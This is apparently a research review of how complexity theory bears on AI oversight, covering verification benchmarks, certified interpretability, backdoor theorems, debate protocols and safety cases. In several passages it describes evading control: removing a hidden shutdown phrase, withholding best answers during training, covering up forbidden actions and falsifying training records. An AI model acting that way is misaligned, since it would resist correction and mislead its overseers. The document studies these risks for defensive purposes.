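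The number of solved instances is a poor guide to performance on typical networks. The sentence benchmark alone supplies 1,080 instances, all on tiny networks. For the convolutional networks, the benchmark's organisers removed images that a simpler method could already verify, which made the test harder than a random sample. Other benchmarks use networks trained to be easier to verify. The official scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so a tool can get a perfect score without solving every instance.

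The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. A language model with a trillion parameters is over 7,000 times larger than VGG16 and about 13 million times larger than the biggest transformer in the table. The transformer's designers shrank it to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle it.

Language models also lack properties precise enough to verify. "The label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255" can be written as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "never helps with an attack" that way. The sentence benchmark comes closest to verifying a property of language. One of its networks is a small classifier that has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier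 on a box that contains the numbers for several rephrasings. The proof covers every point in the box, but a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

One benchmark comes almost directly from the NP-hardness proof. Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark exposes verifiers that give wrong answers. Dedicated 3-SAT programs solve random formulas of this size easily, so a timeout by a neural network verifier would reflect a weakness in the verifier rather than the difficulty of the formula.

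The theorems treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and in the competition Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the tools a second time, accepting violations within a tolerance of one in a million. This mattered most for SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as safe if it finds no violation. Of its 1,122 correct "safe" verdicts, 382 were counted as wrong in the second scoring. An overseer who relied on sampling would have missed these violations and near-violations.

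### Proofs about software that people write

Proving properties of ordinary programs is, in general, even harder than verifying networks. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever crash. Yet Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with unusual inputs.

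One kind of proof shows that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The size limit makes the problem finite, but there are $256^{1000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 bytes, so a proof can't rely on testing each one. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert work, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

These proofs are feasible, probably because programmers usually have a reason to think their code is safe, for example that a counter never exceeds the length of a list. A proof can follow that reason no matter how many possible inputs there are. Claude could also repair a library that had a bug and then prove the repaired version safe, whereas a worst-case theorem applies when the program must be judged as given. Nobody had to trust Claude, the prover, because the verifier was a proof checker that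 accepts only valid proofs.

The 123 libraries show that a problem with no general solution can be manageable for code that people wrote to be understood, but they don't show the same for neural networks, whose weights come from training rather than a programmer's plan. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also stresses that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the code. A library without memory errors, for example, can still compute the wrong answer. Working on compiled code, as Anthropic did, narrows the gap between the model and the program that runs.

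### Explanations with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to search for subnetworks that account for the outputs of four small image networks. They compared two methods that both start with the whole network and remove components one at a time. The usual method checks each removal on sample inputs, while the certified method uses the verifier to check it across a small region around those inputs. They ran each method on 100 batches of inputs per network.

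| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: subnetworks that hold throughout the region | Certified: time | Certified: increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 16% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 26% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 2% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 18% |

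The certified subnetworks all match the network throughout the region, because the method accepts only those that do. More importantly, most of the subnetworks that passed the usual sampling test stopped matching the network after slight changes to the input. Fixing this took only a few more components but 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computation.

A similar problem arises with the components left out of a subnetwork, whose activations researchers usually replace with zeros or averages. When Hadad and colleagues let these activations vary over the range they could take in the region, between 33% and 63% of the subnetworks found using these fixed values still matched the full network. Certifying this as well took up to 90 minutes per subnetwork.

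In some runs, Hadad and colleagues found the smallest possible subnetwork, a problem that is intractable in the worst case. They first looked for blocking sets, groups of components from which every valid subnetwork must include at least one. Suppose the blocking sets are $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{d\}$. The smallest group with a component from each set is $\{b,d\}$, so any valid subnetwork needs at least two components. If a search has already found a valid subnetwork with two components, nothing smaller exists. The argument requires that adding components never breaks a valid subnetwork, which Hadad and colleagues guarantee by restricting how they test for a match. Finding the smallest such group is itself NP-hard, but existing programs often do it quickly. The results show that some small trained networks have structure that makes an exact answer attainable, but they give no estimate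 of how the time would grow for a language model.

Verifiers can also certify sufficient reasons for single decisions, but a program that removes pixels one at a time needs 784 checks for a 784-pixel image. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) make each check faster by merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's score.

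In their example, a network with three inputs gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. When the second and third inputs are fixed and the first varies, class 1's score ranges from 15 to 22 and class 2's from 46 to 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient reason. If the smaller network's ranges do overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the program repeats the check with fewer neurons merged. Bassan and colleagues report that this is much faster than earlier certified methods. They also found that most explanations from methods without guarantees weren't sufficient reasons. Their own guarantee only covers changes to the other pixels within a set distance, so it is weaker than a guarantee over all images.

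In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues set out to prove how accurate a model is by using an understanding of how it works, without running it on every input. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof would run the model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) lists. But if a researcher knows that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can instead examine the weights' effect on each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers.

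Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. Proof length is therefore a possible measure of how good an explanation is. The main obstacle was unstructured noise in the weights. A short proof has to assume that these small errors add up in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel in practice, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Later work extended the approach to other small networks that learn group operations. Gross and Agrawal also contributed to Anthropic's work on software libraries, where proofs about code written by people cover much larger systems.

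### Tracing the computations of language models

Researchers who study large language models mostly accept explanations without proofs. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, drew graphs of which internal features activated which others, and checked some of the steps by changing features inside the original model. They got a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

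The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation. The approximation left errors that the graphs couldn't explain, and it didn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. These limitations come from the method. The researchers weren't trying to find the smallest subnetwork or cover every input, so their failures aren't evidence that the hardness theorems apply.

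Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. An explanation method should therefore be tested on a random network as a control, and should give a clearly better result on the trained one.

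Newer measurements are more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report that short descriptions of neurons in language models predict when those neurons will be active.

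*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. A behaviour that appears once in a million prompts contributes almost nothing to that average, so it could depend on the removed activations. testingthewaters also notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

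Even a correct description of every neuron wouldn't make a network's behaviour easy to verify. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each ReLU has a clear role, such as indicating that the seventh clause is violated. Determining whether the network can reach the forbidden output is still NP-hard, because the difficulty lies in how the parts combine. Readable neurons would help an overseer form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but testing those hypotheses on all inputs would still be a verification problem.

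Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, largely for practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading a model's text may reveal less in future. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions.

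Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. According to Lindsey, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two decisions are evidence about what research teams can achieve with current methods in a few years, not about what any efficient algorithm could achieve.

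### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor may not need a complete account of a model to find out whether it has a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a language model they had trained to have one, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, sometimes give high scores to bad answers.

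Four teams had up to three days to find the objective. The three that could inspect the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Longterm Wiki attributes the successes to interpretability tools, but the teams also searched the training data and used unusual prompts to try to provoke revealing behaviour.

The result suggests that white-box access helps, but the three successful teams also had the training data, so it doesn't show how much each helped. A bank that buys a model from a dishonest supplier couldn't rely on receiving the real data. Four attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate. If they were independent, three successes would be consistent with any true rate from about 19% to 99%, and they may not have been, because all four teams studied the same model. No team examined a clean model, so the exercise doesn't show how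 often auditors would raise a false alarm.

The exercise doesn't test the theorems on undetectable backdoors either. Marks and colleagues gave the model an objective that affected its behaviour in many situations, whereas a signature-based backdoor has no effect until someone submits a valid signature. They also didn't use cryptography to hide the objective in the weights. A more demanding test would give auditors a mixture of clean and altered models, some with a single secret trigger, and would reward the trainers for escaping detection.

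## Whether worst-case theorems describe the models actually trained

Neural network verification is NP-complete, but that result requires only some networks to be hard to verify, and verifiers can still settle thousands of cases in minutes each. How likely an overseer is to encounter a hard network depends on how the network was produced.

### Networks that training merely finds

To prove that verification is NP-hard, a theorist builds a network that encodes a difficult formula. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network.

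How hard a 3-SAT formula is to solve depends heavily on where it comes from. Chip designers routinely run satisfiability solvers on formulas with over a million variables, for example to check that two versions of a circuit agree. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the few choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. On formulas from chip design, the solver can often finish after adding a manageable number of these clauses, probably because engineers build chips from parts whose correctness depends on nearby circuitry. Random formulas with under a thousand variables can be too hard for the same solvers. So can formulas that describe breaking a cipher, even though they are as orderly as formulas from chip design, because cryptographers design ciphers to make these formulas hard to solve.

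Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptographic hardness almost always comes from careful design and that small changes tend to destroy it. This suggests that training, which consists of many small and noisy changes, is unlikely to produce such hardness by accident.

But the paper's own theorem gives an exception. Even if the trainer was honest, a network with a random first layer that meets the theorem's other conditions contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and under standard lattice assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one. Random starting weights alone can therefore make a question about a network hard to answer. The practical harm is limited, because an attacker can't find a pair either unless the trainer planted one.

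Worst-case theorems give little reason to expect oversight and interpretability methods to fail on networks produced by ordinary training, but they don't show that these methods will succeed either. Satisfiability solvers work well because decades of engineering fitted them to one kind of structure, and trained networks may have a different kind or too little of it.

### Networks that someone has tampered with

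A dishonest supplier chooses the network, so an overseer has to plan for the worst one the supplier could build. The backdoor theorems are also stronger than NP-hardness results because they use average-case assumptions to show that nearly every model the supplier produces escapes detection.

The main reply is that these theorems apply only when the auditor can do no more than query the model, or when the supplier uses random features, a frozen random layer or obfuscated weights. An overseer can refuse to buy a model under these conditions. The white-box theorems don't cover a language model trained in the usual way.

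An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson imagines developers hiding a shutdown phrase in a model's weights so well that the model can't find it. The model could get around the phrase by adding code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or by training a successor without the backdoor. Similarly, a bank may be able to remove a backdoor it can't find by smoothing a model it doesn't trust.

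### When training rewards hiding

The dispute is over networks that nobody designed but that training selected for passing the overseer's tests. Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* that developers who penalise bad behaviour may get models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

Worst-case theorems might describe trained models because training searches an enormous space for whatever scores well, including ways of misbehaving that the tests miss. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their impossibility proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, meaning that nobody can work out how it operates. Either kind of obfuscation would prevent an overseer from understanding the network.

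However, a cryptographic backdoor has to fool every efficient test, whereas training rewards a network only for fooling the tests used in training, not those developers hold out. A partial signature check is also useless, so gradual training would give little reward for the steps towards a complete one. These arguments are weaker for a capable model that recognises when someone is evaluating it, since it could behave well on tests it has never seen. Christiano believes that current systems can already recognise this.

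Developers also have a record of the training, which the bank lacks. The proof by Christiano and colleagues uses a punctured key, and a defender who had the original key could compute the right output for any suspicious input and spot the trigger at once. The record of a training run might help in a similar way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, takes this approach. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states that adversarial obfuscation would make analyzing the finished weights hopeless in the worst case, and proposes recording each structure as training adds it. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

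A full training record might be too large to keep, so Eric Neyman of ARC asked whether a short digest could always replace it. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample. Let the training record be a very long number $x$ and the finished model be $b^x$ modulo $N$, where $N$ is the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$. Someone with the record can quickly compute $c^x$ modulo $N$ for any other number $c$, but there is no evident way to do so from the model alone. The remainder of $x$ after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$ would be a short digest, but computing it seems to require factoring $N$. If so, a developer could use the record to answer questions about the model but be unable to shorten it.

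The record is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. An AI system that trains its successor can tamper with the training and falsify the record. The overseer is then in the bank's position, and the cryptographic theorems apply fully.

### Whether training reaches the favourable theorems

Theorems that guarantee good oversight need the same scrutiny. Worst-case analysis suits soundness, because training a debater to win searches for strategies that fool the judge. But completeness guarantees only that a winning honest strategy exists, and does not guarantee that training will find it.

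Lechner and colleagues object to the idea that debate would let people supervise AIs that solve PSPACE problems, because they doubt such AIs could exist. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard model of computation, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. Computers within that limit are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems efficiently in the worst case, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI seems to solve an NP-hard problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein structures, they think it has learned something about the inputs that nature produces.

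The objection undermines the strongest reading of the PSPACE theorem, but debaters only need to handle the questions people ask them. Even that may be difficult, as AlphaFold shows. A model can learn to predict a protein's shape from examples without learning an argument for its prediction that a judge could check step by step. In a debate, such a model would have the right answer but lack the replies needed to defend it, which is the weakness that obfuscated arguments exploit.

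Equilibrium results raise a similar problem. The proof that a good estimator exists in prover-estimator debate uses an exponential-time algorithm, and UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable. Even if it is, that would be a worst-case limit, and training might still find an estimator that copes with the opponents it meets. UK AISI also warns of exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. The theorems assume that players try to win each debate, so they don't cover a debater that loses on purpose to keep training from changing how it behaves later.

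Aaronson's more basic objection is that a theorem such as IP = PSPACE can only be used to verify a mathematical statement, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one. Treating human judgement as an oracle avoids this problem only if people answer correctly.

### Theories between the worst case and practice

Fixed-parameter analysis is meant to identify the quantities that make some instances hard. In verification, one such quantity is the number $k$ of undecided ReLUs, meaning those that could be either active or inactive within the region under study, since a verifier needs to check at most $2^k$ cases. A network with a million ReLUs is manageable if only 20 are undecided, but if 300 are, the bound is too large to be useful.

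This helps explain why verifiers do better on small regions, where fewer ReLUs can change state, but it doesn't yet explain which large networks people can hope to understand. Explaining that would require a quantity that training keeps small, and Adolfi and colleagues showed that small depth and subnetwork size are not enough to make many questions about subnetworks tractable.

UK AISI proposes another model, in which a network is a small circuit on top of heuristic functions. The overseer understands how the circuit combines the functions' outputs but not how the functions compute them. For example, a network might refuse a request if one function classifies it as dangerous and another classifies the user as someone other than a safety researcher. The overseer can read this rule but has no description of how either function works.

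Most encryption needs large circuits, so a small top-level circuit may be unable to contain a signature check. UK AISI asks whether the theorems on undetectable backdoors would still hold if the top-level circuit had to be small. The answer probably depends on the assumptions made about the heuristic functions, because an attacker could put the signature check inside one of them. Even if an overseer knows the top-level circuit, finding out whether any input leads to dangerous behavior may be hard. With ten yes-or-no heuristics, for example, the overseer can examine all 1,024 combinations of their outputs but may still struggle to determine whether any input produces a dangerous one.

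### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A more ambitious proposal starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. In 2025, Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

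The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so the circuit $C$ permutes the strings of $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
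- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

In a random circuit, the property would be an extraordinary coincidence. With $n=20$, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, the probability that none do is about $e^{-2^{20}}$, or one in $10^{455{,}000}$.

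Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ three-bit gates. At $n=20$ there are only about $2^{231{,}000}$ such circuits, far too few for even one to have the property by chance. The circuits that do have it, such as one that flips every bit, have it for a reason.

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is co-NP-hard. Given an ordinary circuit $D$, one can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, that flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$ and otherwise changes nothing. An input ending in zeros then produces an output ending in zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the new circuit has the property exactly when $D$ is unsatisfiable. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most theorists doubt. Allowing the verifier to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes the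 conjecture much weaker.

The allowance also lets the advice be evidence instead of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only $2^n$ cases then matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits makes the property much less surprising, and the verifier may accept that as an explanation.

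Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues show how one might obfuscate any program by randomly rewriting small parts of a reversible circuit, under a new assumption about random reversible circuits. If someone scrambled the bit-flipping circuit this way, its gates might look random. But the original circuit and the random choices that scrambled it would still form a short explanation, which a verifier could check by replaying those choices. Finding that explanation from the scrambled circuit alone would be infeasible.

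If the conjecture is true, it therefore supports only part of what interpretability needs. Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. The conjecture concerns only the first claim, and its explanations needn't make sense to people.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and people should expect them inside AI models. That inference is too strong, because the conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit with the property. A few rare exceptions of each size would refute it, but they would not be evidence about typical trained networks. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that when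 a network has such an unlikely property, the usual reason may be inscrutable.

Published work has so far clarified the question more than answered it. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, but a commenter saw no clear reason to believe the assumption.

Dunbar and Aaronson adapted the question to neural networks, using the property that no input makes every output negative. In a network with random weights and ordinary ReLUs, this is not a coincidence, because different inputs become more alike at each layer. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0, it rises to about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1. The network then gives nearly the same output for every input, and that output is almost never entirely negative.

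Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from each ReLU's output reverses the trend: a correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations shrink toward zero with depth if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Their proof uses an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions it requires width to grow exponentially with depth, which doesn't happen in real networks.

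The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a more practical version of the idea. The goal is a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights and a short explanation of its structure. Given the time needed to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, the method must be at least as accurate as sampling, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

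This could matter most for rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that mechanistic estimates significantly outperform sampling on wide networks with random weights. The method carries an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer. In 2025 ARC also reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer. These results cover networks with little or no learned structure, so they don't yet test whether it is feasible to find explanations of learned behaviour.

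### How secure the assumptions are in December 2026

Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. By then, AI systems had refuted the exponential time hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP, both long-standing conjectures. The refutation is a reason to put less weight on expert consensus.

The lattice assumptions look somewhat less secure than they did in the summer. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic primitive and were not expected to. Since then, Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices and the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in deployed cryptography have shown that AI can find attacks people had missed. Neither is known to apply to the unstructured lattices that the backdoor theorems rely on, so the evidence against those theorems is indirect.

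Sparse PCA has had less scrutiny than lattice problems, which researchers spent years trying to break while NIST chose its post-quantum standards. No deployed cipher depends on sparse PCA. The algorithm for structured lattices doesn't apply to sparse PCA.

Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from several well-studied assumptions. Breaking one of those assumptions would defeat their construction but wouldn't show that obfuscation is impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the schemes they found weak, so outsiders can't yet rule out an effect on obfuscation.

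A successful attack could expose the backdoors that rely on the broken problem, but it could also let a dishonest prover forge the cryptographic proofs that overseers might use to check training or long arguments.

The table gives an observation that would show each main theorem describes a trained model, and not only an ideal or specially built one.

| Theorem | Quantifiers | Main assumption | Observation that would show it applies |
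|---|---|---|---|
| Debate decides PSPACE | For every question, some strategy for the true side beats every reply | Unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs | Debaters on the true side keep winning against opponents trained specifically to beat them |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One honest strategy beats every dishonest debater | The debaters can write out the whole argument | Critics find errors planted at any step of complete arguments about real tasks |
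| Prover-estimator debate | For every Alice, some estimator of bounded size limits her average score | Stable arguments and equally able debaters | With a trained estimator, arguments with planted flaws gain nothing and honest ones still win |
| Debate with block sensitivity | For every question, honesty works against every opponent | Low sensitivity and correct human answers | Honest arguments on real questions stay under a workable limit, and judges almost never err |
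| Black-box backdoors | For every training method, some tampered version passes every efficient query test | Secure digital signatures exist | Someone reads the weights of a model that passed every query test and finds a signature check |
| Backdoors in obfuscated networks | Tampered models pass every efficient test, even one that reads the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Suppliers sell usable obfuscated models, and buyers accept them |
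| Statistically undetectable backdoors | Every test, however slow, has only a small advantage | A frozen random first layer; hard lattice problems for the key to be useful | The trainer of a deployed model produces matching outputs that outsiders can't |
| Verification is NP-complete | Every efficient algorithm fails on some networks | P ≠ NP | Proof times on trained networks keep growing exponentially with size as tools improve |
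| Finding the smallest subnetwork is NP-hard | Every efficient algorithm fails on some networks | P ≠ NP | Successive search methods miss small subnetworks that researchers planted in trained models |
| Limits on a single transformer pass | Every fixed transformer fails on long enough lists of permutations | $\text{TC}^0 \neq \text{NC}^1$ and limited numerical precision | Large models trained to answer without writing still fail beyond a length set by their depth |

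## How complexity-theoretic arguments changed research agendas

A theorem can change what researchers work on even if it doesn't describe any trained model. The best evidence of such a change is a document in which researchers give the theorem as their reason for choosing a problem. Work that merely came after a theorem on the same problem is weaker evidence, because researchers also switch problems when they change jobs, win grants or learn from experiments.

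### Ranking proposals by complexity class

After the 2018 debate paper showed that ideal debate decides PSPACE, Evan Hubinger asked which complexity classes other ways of training AIs could reach. His 2020 *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can question the AI. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any optimally trained AI answer correctly.

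| Class | Proposals that Hubinger first placed there |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| EXP | Market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (everything a program can decide) | Amplification or market making with pointers |

In amplification, an AI learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that AI. In recursive reward modelling, trained assistants help people score the next AI. Market making uses one AI to predict what a person will end up believing, and rewards another for showing the person arguments that change the prediction. A pointer is a short reference to an object too large for anyone to read in full.

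The rankings were only lower bounds, and market making had ranked above amplification only because nobody had yet written down a better proof for amplification. A commenter soon supplied one, showing that amplification reaches EXP without pointers. To find out whether a program that runs for $2^n$ steps accepts its input, a person can ask what a particular memory cell contains at a particular time. Writing down the cell and the time takes about $n$ bits each, and the answer depends on a few cells one step earlier, which the person can ask copies about. Each question is easy, although the chain of questions is $2^n$ steps long. Hubinger agreed and marked the list as out of date.

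Another commenter made the more basic objection that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build an AI that plays these games optimally. The commenter added that the safety arguments for the proposals assumed optimal play, so they would not cover any AI that people could build. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal play don't automatically carry over to real models, but thought this only meant that researchers should look for guarantees that don't depend on optimal play. He described the proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the proposals are.

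Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, also read them as analogies. He compared them to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Such proofs are a reason to trust the algorithm somewhat more, even though the conditions never hold. Shah found the original debate proof more convincing than the new ones because it narrows a disagreement the way a real debate would, whereas the new ones simulate a computer step by step. He also pointed out that people have fixed limits, while complexity classes describe how difficulty grows. A person can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Multiplication is in P, but a person can't multiply a trillion numbers.

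There is little evidence that the ranking changed anyone's plans. UK AISI's later complexity-theory agenda covers computing requirements, errors and equilibria, and its suggested reading on debate omits Hubinger's post. The 2018 paper had far more influence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on a programme of debates between AIs with human moderators, traces the programme back to that paper. But the talk credits the paper for the idea of debate, which doesn't show that the PSPACE theorem mattered.

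### Debate research after obfuscated arguments

In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to study debate using people in place of AIs. A team including Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang ran such debates and, as Barnes and colleagues describe, changed the rules when dishonest debaters found ways to win. The team wanted rules that would let a judge learn anything the AI knew from a manageable number of human judgements. At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments and that the problem might also limit amplification.

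By April 2021 Barnes, still at OpenAI, was discussing imitative generalisation as a supplement to debate in an interview with Filan (2021). In this method, an AI looks for written notes that help people make better predictions, then learns to imitate people who have the notes. The timing suggests that obfuscated arguments prompted the search for a supplement. But Christiano left OpenAI early in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, and Irving had already moved to DeepMind, so the original programme might have ended at about the same time even without the negative result.

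Obfuscated arguments had much more effect on the theory of debate than on experimenters, who continued to run debates about hidden texts. Li and colleagues call obfuscated arguments a major obstacle that left debate's early promise "in doubt", and the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate has "Avoiding Obfuscation" in its title. This is strong evidence of influence, because the theorists say which problem they are trying to solve. Much of this work also depended on the continued interest of Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal and the protocols of 2023 and 2025, and became chief scientist of UK AISI.

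### The safety case sketch

By April 2025 UK AISI had a new alignment team that did and funded research, as Pfau explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI said the team planned to turn alignment proposals into safety case sketches, leave gaps where evidence was missing, and get other researchers to fill them. The team would start with honesty and with asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as training or problem size grows.

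The format didn't come from complexity theory. Other industries already used safety cases, and UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* had proposed writing sketches for AI in 2024. Complexity theory supplied part of the content of a sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

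1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The AI won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in this setting.

Theorems on debate bear mainly on the second claim. The first needs evidence that the AI isn't withholding its best moves during training, and the third relies on continuing to train it after deployment. Even with a perfect debate protocol, most of the safety case would need other support.

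Specialists in safety engineering have criticised how alignment researchers build safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how these researchers have borrowed from safety engineering, and develops its own case study on deceptive AIs and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. This objection would apply even if every theorem on debate were correct.

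### The Alignment Project

UK AISI turned these gaps into research questions for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The Project's complexity-theory agenda cites the safety case sketch for the claim that every existing debate protocol falls short in some way. It then lists ten problems, nine of which refer to prover-estimator debate. Some come directly from the proof, such as whether the estimator's circuit can be smaller and whether Alice can manage with less accurate probabilities. Another is to find a protocol that restores counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate dropped.

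UK AISI also asks for a theorem about honesty for questions that debate can't answer correctly. It tentatively defines a debater as honest if no small circuit with access to the debater can predict much better than chance when the debater's computation will go wrong. A debater that met this definition could still be mistaken, but not because it ignored a simple warning sign available to it. When a question has no sufficiently stable argument, existing theorems guarantee nothing, but this kind of result might at least guarantee that the AI gives its best guess.

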